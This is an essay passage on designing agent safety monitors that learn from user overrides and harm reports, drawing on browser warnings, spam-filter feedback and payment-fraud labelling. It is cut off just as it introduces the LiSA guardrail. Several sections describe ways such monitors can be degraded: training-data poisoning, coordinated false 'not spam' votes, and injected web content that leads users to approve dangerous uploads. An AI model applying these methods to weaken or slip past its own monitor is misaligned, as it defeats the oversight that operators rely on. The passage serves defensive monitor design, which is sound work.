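Browser designers face a similar choice about how long to remember that a user ignored a warning about a site's security certificate. Remembering the decision forever makes a mistake permanent, but if the browser forgets it at once, the user sees the same false alarm repeatedly. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, tested six ways of storing these decisions in Google Chrome and measured the results on 1.6 million warnings.

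They tracked how often users obeyed warnings. They also tracked "regret", which is how often users who had ignored a warning obeyed it when it reappeared.

| How long Chrome remembered the decision | Warnings obeyed | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

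Google chose one week because Weinberger and Felt would accept at most five more points of regret than with the original policy. They admit that regret is an imperfect measure, since a distracted user may obey a warning without changing their mind. Still, the results suggest that repeating a warning too soon makes people less likely to obey it.

When a permission expires, the agent monitor goes back to blocking the actions it covered, which gives the operator new evidence about them. If the permission in the worked example lapsed for one week in ten, the operator would again see 100 blocked actions, five of them dangerous. But users would probably override most of those blocks, as they did before. In Chrome, about four in five people who saw the same warning again after a week ignored it again. An expiry date is therefore more useful for prompting an independent review than for giving the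 user a second chance to decide.

Chrome also removes an exception as soon as the site presents a valid certificate. An agent operator could similarly end an exception when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, permission to change a database could end when the migration is finished.

### Changing the boundary instead of the monitor

Many wrong blocks come from a few harmless routines, and the operator can often deal with those without changing the monitor's judgement. For example, OpenAI advises fixing the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. A user can let Codex write to one scratch directory or run "cargo test", which tests Rust code.

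Suppose 80 of the 95 wrong blocks in the worked example are for writes to one scratch directory. If the user allows writes to that directory, the monitor blocks 20 actions a week instead of 100 and still stops all five dangerous ones. One in four blocks is now correct, up from one in 20, so users have more reason to read them. Training on the same 80 overrides might also have removed those blocks, but it could have taught the monitor to allow similar writes elsewhere.

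Anthropic gives similar advice about repeated blocks on one destination, which usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Listing a server as trusted lets the agent send data there, but not delete anything on it.

Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee, because the command never reaches the classifier. Users can make auto mode send every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay. Otherwise, actions that a rule allows produce no blocks or overrides, so the operator has to include them in random audits to find out whether the rule was a mistake.

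## What email spam filters learned from report buttons

Email providers have collected users' judgments about spam for about two decades and have published a good deal about what went wrong. A "Report spam" click resembles a missed-harm report, because the user thinks the filter should have stopped the message, and a "Not spam" click resembles a false positive report.

### Where a click goes

A personal filter learns from one person's clicks and affects only that person's inbox, while a shared filter learns from many people's clicks and applies to all of them. Clicks can also change a sender's reputation, which is a running score for the computer or domain that a message came from.

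*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google used clicks on Gmail's report buttons. Google scored each source of mail by counting the messages that its classifiers or users had identified as spam or as good mail. Mail from sources with very low scores went straight to spam. Google also used the clicks to train a system that worked out new filtering rules. The paper is undated and cites nothing later than 2007, so Gmail may well work differently now.

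Google wanted these scores to update quickly because phishers can change a campaign's content and source within hours. The first recipients to report a message protect people who would have received it later.

Email feedback is lopsided in the opposite direction from feedback on agents. The agent operator in the running example received about 2,600 signals to allow something for every signal to block something. Email users see missed spam in their inbox, but according to Taylor and colleagues, many hardly ever open the folder where wrongly blocked mail goes. An email provider therefore probably receives far more reports of missed spam than of wrongly blocked mail, so its filter is more likely to become too strict without anyone noticing.

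In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh report a possible example. They forwarded one person's email to a commercial webmail service, which put 4.2% of the good messages in the spam folder. Surprised by this, they checked a month of these errors by hand and confirmed that all of them, about 30 messages, had gone to the spam folder.

A missing report can be misleading in email too. If 30% of recipients report a new kind of spam and the provider treats every unreported copy as good mail, 70% of the copies will be mislabeled in the training data. Taylor and colleagues warn of this problem and mention that Google used several rules of thumb to choose its training examples, but they don't say what the rules were.

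### Gray mail

Some messages have no single correct label. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, studied messages that one person could reasonably call spam and another could reasonably want, such as a shop's newsletter. A shared filter that ignores personal preferences has to treat every copy the same way. If a share q of the recipients consider the newsletter spam, the lowest error rate it can achieve is

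the smaller of q and 1 − q

Gray mail is email that some recipients want and others consider spam. If 60% of recipients call a message spam, a filter that treats everyone the same will be wrong for at least 40% of them, and collecting more reports won't change that. Chang and colleagues added a small model of each user's preferences to a shared filter, and the combined filter caught as much as 40% more of the spam in gray mail.

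Personal spam filters can be very small. Sculley and Cormack (2009), in *Going Mini*, tested personal filters that used between 2 and 64 features of a message, while a full filter might use a million. When combined with a shared filter, the small filters matched or beat the best full-sized ones.

A personal filter also needs few labels if its owner labels the right messages. Cormack and Mojdeh tested a filter that set aside the messages it classified with low confidence, 3,843 out of 266,424, for its owner to label. It missed 0.04% of spam, while the webmail service missed 0.81% at the same false positive rate. This was one person's mail, and 97% of it was spam, so other people might see a smaller gain.

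Some users would want an agent to delete a customer database and others would be horrified, so the action is a little like gray mail, which some recipients want and others consider spam. A user's own rules for an agent work roughly like a personal spam filter. But a bad personal filter mostly hurts its owner, while an exception added by one developer can let an agent overwrite a colleague's work.

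Users can also be wrong about an agent's action in more ways than they can about spam. Google defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, so a user who clicks "Not spam" on a newsletter can hardly be mistaken. A user who clicks it on a phishing message probably is mistaken, because the message has fooled them. For this reason, and because phishing can have severe consequences, Taylor and colleagues suggest treating it more aggressively than ordinary advertising. Many dangerous agent actions are more like phishing than newsletters, because users can mistake them for safe and the consequences can be severe.

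### What honest mistakes do to a filter

In 2006, a public website called SpamOrHam asked visitors whether random messages from a research collection were spam. The collection's organisers had already carefully labelled its 92,189 messages. Virus Bulletin (2006), a computer security magazine, reported that many visitors mistook a fake PayPal message for a real one and real airline marketing for spam.

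*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) compared these votes with the organisers' labels on 80,476 messages and found that they differed on about 7%. Voters marked 10.5% of the legitimate messages as spam and 4.2% of the spam as legitimate.

These errors do much less harm than the ones in the running example, both because there are fewer of them and because they barely move the right cut-off. With r1 (the chance that spam gets the label "good") at 0.042 and r0 (the chance that good mail gets the label "spam") at 0.105, the right cut-off is (1 − 0.042 + 0.105)/2, or about 0.53, so a filter that keeps the usual 0.5 loses very little. For the overrides in the running example, the right cut-off was 0.225, and a monitor that kept 0.5 blocked nothing. Email filters' success with noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could cope with overrides.

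Even these milder errors made filters less accurate. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) found that noisy feedback could harm or even break filters that were nearly perfect when trained on accurate labels. Cormack and Kołcz then trained 17 filters on the SpamOrHam votes. The table shows some of the filters' error rates, with each filter's cut-off set so that its false positive rate equalled its miss rate.

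| Type of filter | Standard version | Version meant to tolerate wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.37% | 0.85% |
| Logistic regression | 3.61% | 1.26% |
| Bogofilter (open source) | 2.01% | 1.65% |
| Naive Bayes | 3.60% | 3.88% |

The researchers changed a setting on the support vector machine so that it fit the training labels less closely. They made the logistic regression filter learn more slowly, so that no single label could change it much. For the other two filters, they combined eight copies of each, with each copy trained on an eighth of the messages. This helped Bogofilter but not naive Bayes. For comparison, logistic regression trained on accurate labels has achieved an error rate below 0.5% on the same collection.

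The best filter made far fewer errors than the people who trained it. This can happen when people's mistakes are scattered, because correct votes on similar messages outnumber the wrong ones, but not when people keep making the same mistake. Cormack and Mojdeh showed the difference by training personal filters on a commercial filter's verdicts, without human feedback. The commercial filter missed 6.64% of spam. A naive Bayes filter trained on its verdicts missed only 0.29% at the same false positive rate, but a logistic regression filter missed 5.98%, because it had learned the commercial filter's errors. If users nearly always approve one type of command without looking, a monitor trained on their overrides is likely to copy those approvals too.

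Noisy labels also make testing unreliable. When Cormack and Kołcz measured the two support vector machines against visitors' votes, the error rates were 6.76% and 9.71%, so the second filter looked only 44% worse. In the table, it makes about six times as many errors as the first. The table's rates come from better labels, which Cormack and Kołcz built by combining the filters' own verdicts, though they admit that these labels may contain mistakes that all the filters share. Against the organisers' labels, the two rates were 1.82% and 5.99%, still a large gap.

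The 2008 study concluded that people's real mistakes hurt filters more than random errors did. Cormack and Kołcz dispute this, arguing that wrong labels in the test data distorted the result for the best filter.

They also estimated the voters' error rate from how often voters disagreed. Two random votes on the same message differed about 10% of the time. If each voter errs independently with probability e, two votes differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which gives an error rate of about 5%. An agent operator could estimate its reviewers' error rate the same way, without knowing the right answers, by having two of them judge the same sample of blocks. The estimate leaves out mistakes that both reviewers make, so it wouldn't count a well-disguised upload that fools them both.

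The error rate can also vary widely between sets of messages. Sculley and Cormack (2009) give human error rates of 4%, 5% and 16% for three email collections. An operator who measured the rate once and assumed it was constant could be off by a factor of four.

### False votes from hijacked accounts

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts and cast "Not spam" votes on the spammers' own messages. The votes improved the sending address's record, so the spammer could keep using it for longer. Ramachandran and colleagues studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider, explained why existing methods couldn't detect the attack, and developed one that finds the hijacked accounts by clustering.

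Spammers can outvote the honest recipients of a large email campaign when few of them vote. Suppose a campaign reaches 10,000 inboxes, and 100 people click "Report spam" while five click "Not spam". About 95% of the votes are for spam. If the spammer then uses 400 hijacked accounts to click "Not spam", that share drops to about 20%, even though those accounts are only 4% of the recipients.

Gmail faced similar campaigns. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to shift Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as not spam. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say how much extra spam got through.

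He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. He also advises against letting feedback trigger a penalty before anyone has checked that it is authentic and compared it with other evidence. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so a spammer had to get past all of them. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2008) also proposed weighting spam reports by the reporter's record.

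An agent operator would probably find such a campaign harder to spot. Few people move mail out of the spam folder, so a sudden wave of "Not spam" votes looks odd, but overrides are routine, so a few dozen false ones would barely change the total.

### Poisoning a filter with correct labels

An attacker can corrupt a filter even when users label every message correctly. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, by sending it spam stuffed with ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

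SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out an adjustment for rare words, the score is

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of good mail containing it)

Suppose a filter has seen 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 50 of the good ones and five of the spam. The word's score is 0.09, so it counts as a sign of good mail. If the attacker sends 101 messages that each contain "meeting", the score rises to 0.68. The same 101 messages can also raise the score of every other word they contain.

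In the experiment, attack messages that made up 1% of the training data caused SpamBayes to mark 36% of good mail as spam or "unsure". Nelson and colleagues point out that users would then have to search through the blocked mail or turn the filter off, and either way they would see more spam. An attacker could try the same attack on an agent monitor by getting it to learn from genuinely dangerous actions padded with harmless commands.

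Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures what each message does to the filter before letting it into the training data. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a separate test set of 50 from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the message in question.
3. Compare how many test messages each filter gets wrong.
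4. Repeat with new random sets, five times in all, and average the difference.
5. Reject the message if it makes the filter clearly worse.

Every attack message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. The trial was small, and the attack was crude.

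The defence failed against a more focused attack, meant to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Training the filter on spam that contains the competitor's name and products doesn't measurably worsen its results on a test set with no such bids. A false report about a rare agent action would get past such a defence for the same reason, unless the operator's test set included that kind of action.

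Testing 15,000 reports a month in this way would also take about 150,000 training runs, because each report needs two filters in each of five rounds. That may be feasible for a filter that counts words in 20 messages, but hardly for a monitor built on a large language model. The operator could test reports in batches, such as all those from one organisation, but the test could then miss a few bad reports among many good ones.

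The test labels also have to be correct. If they come from overrides, 60% of the blocked dangerous actions in the running example are labelled "safe". A truthful missed-harm report would then lower the monitor's test score, and the defence could reject the report.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to repair the filter by resetting its thresholds after the attack. The filter stopped sending good mail to spam, but it labeled nearly all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training data.

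### Why another study found so little damage

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, got a much more reassuring result for text messages. They trained a detector largely on spam that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo, then added false reports. With up to 5% false reports, the share of spam it caught fell from 99.5% to no lower than 97.9%. They consider a higher percentage unrealistic because their data came from about 61,000 accounts and an attacker might control only a few hundred.

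But these false reports marked harmless messages as spam. The experiment didn't test false "Not spam" votes, which spammers used in webmail to vouch for their own messages. For an agent operator, it therefore tests false reports of missed harm, not false overrides.

Part of the contrast with SpamBayes comes from message length. Nelson and colleagues' most damaging realistic attack put about 90,000 different words into each email, far more than a text message can hold. When those emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. Li and colleagues also used a language model that processes words in context, which is probably harder to mislead than a filter that scores each word separately.

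The attacker's aim mattered at least as much. In the reassuring test, the false reports were random tweets on many subjects, so they didn't push the detector in any one direction. In another test, Li and colleagues inserted a well-known brand name into every false report. With only 1% false reports, the detector misclassified up to 54% of harmless messages containing the brand name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

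The attack also worked when they inserted the brand name into genuine spam. A person checking those reports would find every label correct. Besides checking each label, the operator therefore has to look for details that keep recurring, such as one company's name or one server's address.

### Asking people about randomly chosen mail

Report buttons produce labels mainly for the filter's mistakes, and only for the ones that people notice. Microsoft's email service Hotmail therefore also asked users to label messages it had chosen. In *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite analysed junk mail that 100,000 of these volunteers had identified. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 people a day whether a message sent to them was spam.

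According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, Microsoft sent random invitations to join the panel to people who had held an account for at least six months. Users couldn't volunteer. The panel covered 200 countries, and 60% of its members used Hotmail in a language other than English. Inviting users this way keeps out people who would volunteer in order to cheat and makes it harder for a spammer with new accounts to get in. Some bias remains because people can decline.

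*Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent for this kind of polling, describes a system that can also select messages the existing filter classifies as spam. It delivers them for labeling without moving or deleting them. The provider therefore gets labels for both allowed and blocked mail, including correct blocks that nobody would have thought to report.

Users' answers can be wrong even when the messages are picked at random. Cormack and Kołcz also studied 198,574 messages that a large email provider had picked at random and asked the recipients to label. The best filter's error rate was 4.49% when measured against the recipients' answers, but 1.07% when measured against the combined results of several filters. This suggests that many of the filter's apparent errors were the recipients' mistakes.

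An agent operator could poll users in the same way about a random sample of allowed actions. Users often know whether they wanted an action, which an outside expert doesn't. But they may be no better at spotting a disguised leak when polled than they were when it happened, so polls can't replace expert audits. The operator also can't let suspicious actions through, as the email method does, because a deletion may be impossible to undo.

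### Thousands of recipients or one user

Even if many users could vote on the same agent action, it might not help. If 11 people vote on a spam message and each is independently wrong 7% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about once in 25,000 messages. But if 11 users each have a 60% chance of overriding a correct block on the same dangerous action, as in the running example, the majority will be wrong 75% of the time, so adding voters makes the result worse. The same would happen in email with a phishing message that fools most of its recipients.

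An agent's action usually doesn't have 11 voters. Copies of a spam message are nearly identical and mean much the same thing to every recipient. But the same command to delete a folder named "build" may appear in a thousand projects, where it is harmless in 999 and destroys the only copy of something in the other. An operator who groups actions by their text will count all thousand cases as agreement about a single action.

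Email providers can also learn from their misses without much harm. When a filter blocks a campaign after 20 reports, 20 people have been annoyed and thousands of others are spared. But 20 users may have lost their work before a monitor gets the 20 missed-harm reports it needs to block a type of deletion.

The email approach fits one kind of agent problem well. A web page with injected content can reach thousands of agents, much as a spam campaign reaches thousands of inboxes. A single credible report could be enough for the operator to block the page for everyone within minutes. If the report is false, agents lose access to only that page until somebody checks it.

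## What payment fraud systems learned from disputes and customer confirmations

Thousands of recipients can vote on the same spam message, but a bank that doubts a payment can ask only one customer, who may be mistaken, dishonest or under a criminal's influence. Agent operators are in much the same position. Banks have an advantage over them because they often learn the truth about a payment weeks later, when the customer reads a statement.

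### Three labels for one payment

Suppose a thief buys a television with a stolen card number. The bank can find out fastest by messaging the customer to ask, "Was this you?" The answer may arrive within minutes, but the bank only asks about payments that already look suspicious.

An investigator's verdict takes longer. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds, a model scores the payments that get through, and investigators phone cardholders about the riskiest ones. The verdict still depends heavily on what the cardholder says, but an investigator who finds a fraud typically checks all the card's recent payments too, so one call can label several payments.

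The slowest label is the chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller after the cardholder disputes the payment. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat (2018) says a cardholder may take from a week to two months to notice and dispute a fraud. In the talk's example, Stripe therefore leaves the latest 60 days of payments out of its training data.

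The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe counts a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. Treating silence as approval is more reasonable for payments than for agent commands, because a statement lists every payment with its amount, and a customer who spots a fraudulent one can usually get the money back. Someone whose agent ran 300 commands yesterday has a log of them but little reason to read it, and in the running example the same assumption would mislabel 98 of the 100 misses.

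### Combining fast labels with slow ones

Investigators' verdicts are recent, but they cover only the few payments that the current model found most suspicious. The later labels cover nearly every payment, but by the time they arrive, criminals may have moved on to something else. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind of label and averaged the two scores:

combined score = 0.5 × (score from the verdict model) + 0.5 × (score from the delayed-label model)

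They tested this on more than 75 million online card payments from European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. The larger of their two data sets has roughly 180,000 payments a day. A single model trained on all the labels would learn from about 700 recent card checks and 1.4 million older payments, so the checks would have little influence on it.

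On both data sets, the combined model's alerts contained a larger share of real frauds than the single model's. To test how the models handled sudden change, the researchers joined non-consecutive months to create ten abrupt shifts, and measured what share of the 100 cards checked each day were fraudulent. That share fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for a model with only delayed labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same pair of models and also describes the investigators' feedback as very important for keeping up with change.

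Used alone, the verdict model was good at picking the riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general, because it was trained on very few ordinary ones. An agent monitor has to assess ordinary actions as well as suspicious ones, so one trained only on overrides would probably have the same weakness.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried other weights, but even choosing the best weight each day with hindsight barely improved on equal weights. This result doesn't justify giving overrides half the weight in an agent monitor, because the fast labels in the study represent the verdicts of professionals who have phoned the customer, and an override is closer to the customer's own quick reply. The experiment also replayed old payments, so the simulated investigators' verdicts always matched the recorded labels. Any fraud that nobody had disputed counted as a genuine payment in both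 training and testing.

They also tried to correct the selection bias in the verdicts by giving less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators were most likely to check, but the alerts became less precise. Those payments are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the model learned less from the cases it was supposed to find. The same technique worked when the researchers drew the recent labels at random from payments above €500. An operator who reweights overrides to match ordinary traffic could likewise cause a monitor to learn less from the cases it is supposed to catch.

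### Letting some suspect payments through

When a bank or payment company declines a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Manapat reports that a year after Stripe's first model went live, Stripe trained a new one with the same method and the same amount of data, and it performed much worse. Criminals had adapted somewhat, but Manapat says the main reason was that the first model had been blocking the frauds it detected, so the new training data contained mostly the ones it had missed.

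The remedy is to let a small random share of the suspect payments go through and wait to see whether anyone disputes them. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments, in which the model blocks all but a random 5% of those scoring above 50.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments with a known outcome | 900,000 | 5,000 |
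| Frauds among those | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each payment let through counts as 20, under the same weighting formula as in a random audit. The model therefore recognises an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a miss rate of 11%. Without the weights, it would seem to recognise only 4,000 of 14,000, a miss rate of 71%. Of the 5,000 payments let through, 1,000 were legitimate, so about 20% of the blocks are wrong.

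Stripe can use the same records to test a new threshold without applying it to live payments. In another of Manapat's examples, the payments that would normally have been blocked but were let through include a legitimate one with a weight of 4 and a fraudulent one with a weight of 5. Blocking payments that score above 50 would stop both, so fraud would make up 56% of the blocked weight. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the legitimate payment through and still stop the fraudulent one.

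Letting through 5% of all the payments a model would block wastes money on near-certain frauds. Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. But a single payment can then count as 10,000 payments in the estimates. When Stripe tracked its models over a moving 90-day window, the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

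The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a thief whose card fails will often try again. Manapat therefore suggests allowing or blocking each checkout session as a whole. Agents also retry, so an operator should treat a blocked command and the agent's attempts to work around it as one case.

### Running the blocked action on a copy

If the operator in the running example let through a random 5% of blocked actions, about 295 actions would go through, 45 of them dangerous, and the miss rate would rise from 10% to 14.5%. For a card company, 45 frauds are a manageable expense. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the average online, phone or mail-order card fraud in 2025 cost £132, so 45 would cost about £5,900. Manapat imagines a monthly budget for fraud losses accepted deliberately. An agent operator can't budget for 45 dangerous actions in the same way,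 because one of them might delete a customer database.

The operator can instead run some blocked actions on a copy. For the remote branches in the Claude Code example, a test run on a cloned repository would show which commits exist nowhere else. For an upload, the operator could send the file to a fake server and check it for passwords. A test run cannot show whether a colleague still needs one of the branches or whether the real server belongs to the user's company, so someone has to find that out separately. The copy may also contain confidential data that needs protecting.

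Letting actions through at random in real use is still reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, such as when writing to a temporary folder. The results would apply only to actions of that kind.

### Customers who dispute their own purchases

Some chargebacks are false. A customer may buy something, receive it and then tell the bank that somebody else made the purchase, which the industry calls first-party or "friendly" fraud. Other customers make the same claim honestly, because they don't recognise the seller's name on the statement or don't know that a relative used the card. These disputes are hard to count because a lie about a purchase can look much like a real report of a stolen card.

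Even a low rate of false disputes can make many fraud labels wrong, because real fraud is so rare. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. Suppose customers dispute all 1,000 frauds in a million payments and also one in every 2,000 genuine payments. The genuine payments add about 500 disputes, so a third of the "fraud" labels are false. Manapat's model predicts whether a cardholder will dispute a payment as fraud, so it would learn to block the kinds of purchase that dishonest customers later deny making.

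This error makes a fraud model stricter, whereas false overrides make an agent monitor more permissive. In both cases, the person supplying the label benefits from giving one answer. A customer who disputes a payment may get a refund, and a user who overrides a block can keep working. If an agent operator compensated users for harm, reports of missed harm would have the same problem as chargebacks. A user who told an agent to delete a table and later regretted it could report that the agent had acted without being told to.

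Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reported in July 2026 that consumers had made about 438,300 scam claims over 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified for reimbursement. The other 31% included civil disputes, in which a customer may have a real grievance against a genuine business, so they weren't necessarily false. But a bank that labelled every claim "fraud" would have mislabelled many of them. Checking the claims was feasible even at around 800 a day across the industry, and banks closed 82% within five business days.

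### Customers who confirm a fraudulent payment

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves. British victims lost £316 million this way in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to data from the banks' trade body UK Finance reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The number of cases rose by 25% to 138,345.

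If the bank asks "Was this you?", a scam victim can truthfully answer yes. The question distinguishes the customer from a thief, but it doesn't reveal that the customer believes something false. Similarly, a user deceived by injected content about a "routine licence check" really does want the upload that the monitor prompts them to confirm. These scams are probably the closest precedent in other fields for a user who overrides a block under the influence of injected content.

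UK Finance divides authorised push payment (APP) scams into two groups, a distinction that is useful for designing warnings. In the first, the customer means to pay someone legitimate, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can check whether the name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't, which tells the customer something new. These scams made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

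In the second group, the customer pays the person they intended to pay, but that person is a criminal who is faking a romance or selling an investment or goods that don't exist. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance says people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings, but it gives no figure. Banks also have an interest in the argument because they want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. Still, a general warning about scams probably does little for somebody who is sure they aren't being scammed. A monitor's warning is likewise more useful if it names a fact the user can check, such as "this server doesn't belong to your company".

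Repeated confirmations can make a scam look safer. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, usually small ones at first. If a bank's model treated each confirmation as proof that a payment was genuine, it would label several payments to the criminal's account as genuine before the victim realised it was a scam. The victim's report should count for more than all of those confirmations. The bank also has to correct the earlier labels, as investigators do when they check a card's other recent payments.

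An agent operator can do the same when somebody discovers a malicious web page. Every approval a user gave after the agent read that page becomes suspect, even if the approved action seemed unrelated to the page. To find these approvals, the operator has to keep a record of what the agent had read before each one.

The comparison has limits, because a romance scammer may work on a victim for months, while injected content may have only one session. But injected content reaches the user through an agent the user already trusts, so deceiving the user may not take as long.

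### Late reports and the apparent success of a policy

Some victims of investment and romance scams take years to realise they have been defrauded. This delay makes it hard to judge whether a change to a fraud system has worked, as a recent disagreement in Britain shows.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, a review it commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics found that the policy had reduced losses by about £73 million a year. However, UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. It attributes the discrepancy to differences in method and warns that figures based on the payment date give an incomplete picture.

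UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, so its 2025 total includes scams from earlier years. Figures based on payment dates miss some recent scams because the victims haven't reported them yet. The two sets of figures also cover different kinds of payment, so late reports may explain only part of the gap between them.

An agent operator will face the same difficulty with every update. Suppose users eventually report 20 harmful actions from each month, but only five of those reports arrive within the first month. An operator who compares the first month after an update with all the reports from an earlier month will see a 75% fall in reported harm even if nothing has changed. A fair comparison counts only the reports that arrived within the same amount of time for each month.

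### Who pays when a scam gets through

The British reimbursement rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities. They apply to payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts through the two main systems for instant and high-value transfers, and victims must claim within 13 months. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer didn't take enough care, but banks rejected only 3% of claims for that reason in the first 18 months. Victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases the rules cover. So under these rules, customers rarely bear the loss just because they confirmed the payment.

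Refunds also improve the labels, because they give victims a reason to report what happened even if they feel foolish. Users of agents often have no such reason, so someone who approved a command that leaked a password may change the password and say nothing.

The rules also make banks pay for the scams they fail to stop. According to the PSR, the firms that previously had the highest levels of APP fraud improved the most. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger controls appear to have made some payments more cumbersome, but found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. An agent operator has the opposite incentive if it loses customers over wrong blocks but pays nothing for most of the harm it misses. Compensating users would change that, but would also lead to some false claims.

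The PSR says it has seen no sign that the prospect of a refund has made people significantly less cautious. It points to the small share of claims that banks reject because the customer wasn't careful enough, but this is fairly weak evidence, since the share also depends on how strictly banks judge their customers. The PSR plans a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026.

### Holding a suspect payment

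A British bank that doubts a customer's confirmation can delay the outgoing payment. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 allow a delay of up to four business days if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is defrauding the customer. The bank can use the time to contact the customer or the police.

A delay is most useful if someone new questions the customer. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to spot customers who may be victims of fraud and call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff raised the alarm, and the police arrested the two men in the van. The customers would probably have confirmed the payment if the bank had only sent them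 a message asking about it.

UK Finance, which helped to launch the scheme, says it led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. The savings figure doesn't show how many customers would have changed their minds anyway, or how many made the payment later by another route.

An agent operator could hold an overridden action in the same way before it runs. In the running example, users override 4,745 wrong blocks and 540 correct ones. If an hour's delay and a second look led users to withdraw half of the 540 overrides, the operator would prevent 270 dangerous actions and delay 4,745 safe ones. Few users would keep accepting about 18 delayed safe actions for each dangerous one prevented.

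The ratio improves if the operator delays only irreversible actions. Suppose these make up half of the dangerous overrides but only a tenth of the safe ones. The operator would then prevent 135 dangerous actions and delay about 475 safe ones, or between three and four safe actions for each dangerous one. For deletions, the software can often avoid the delay by moving the files to a recoverable folder and erasing them a week later. That doesn't work for data sent to an outside server, so a delay is most useful for uploads.

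The second look should come through a different channel from the first. A user who has just read the agent's explanation is likely to approve the same request again. A colleague, or the user looking at a separate screen that shows only the file and its destination, is more likely to notice a problem. If the user or colleague still approves the action, the operator also gets a better label than the original click, though a convincing enough story can still mislead people on a second look.

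### Creating late evidence for agents

Agents have no chargebacks, so an operator who wants labels after the fact has to collect them another way. One option is a weekly statement that lists the files an agent permanently deleted, the data it sent elsewhere and the permissions it changed. The user could mark anything they hadn't wanted. A short list of serious actions is easier to check than a full log, and by the time the statement arrives, the user no longer needs those actions to go through to finish a task.

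The operator can also look for signs of harm without asking anyone. If someone restores a deleted branch from a backup within a month, the deletion was probably a mistake. If a password appears in a public repository after an agent's push, the operator can trace it to the action that put it there. In either case, the operator should review the "safe" label that an earlier override gave the action.

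Banks still have an easier task, because a fraudulent payment takes a specific sum from someone who can notice it is missing. When an agent leaks a confidential file, the owner still has the file, so even someone who reads the weekly statement carefully may not realise the upload did harm.

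## Agent guardrails that adapt to user reports, and how they performed

A few research teams have built agent monitors, which they usually call guardrails, that learn from reported mistakes. The most fully documented is LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), by Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) at Google and Seoul National University. LiSA leaves the guardrail's model unchanged and stores what it learns as short written policies, which the model reads when a similar case comes up.

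### How LiSA turns reports into policies

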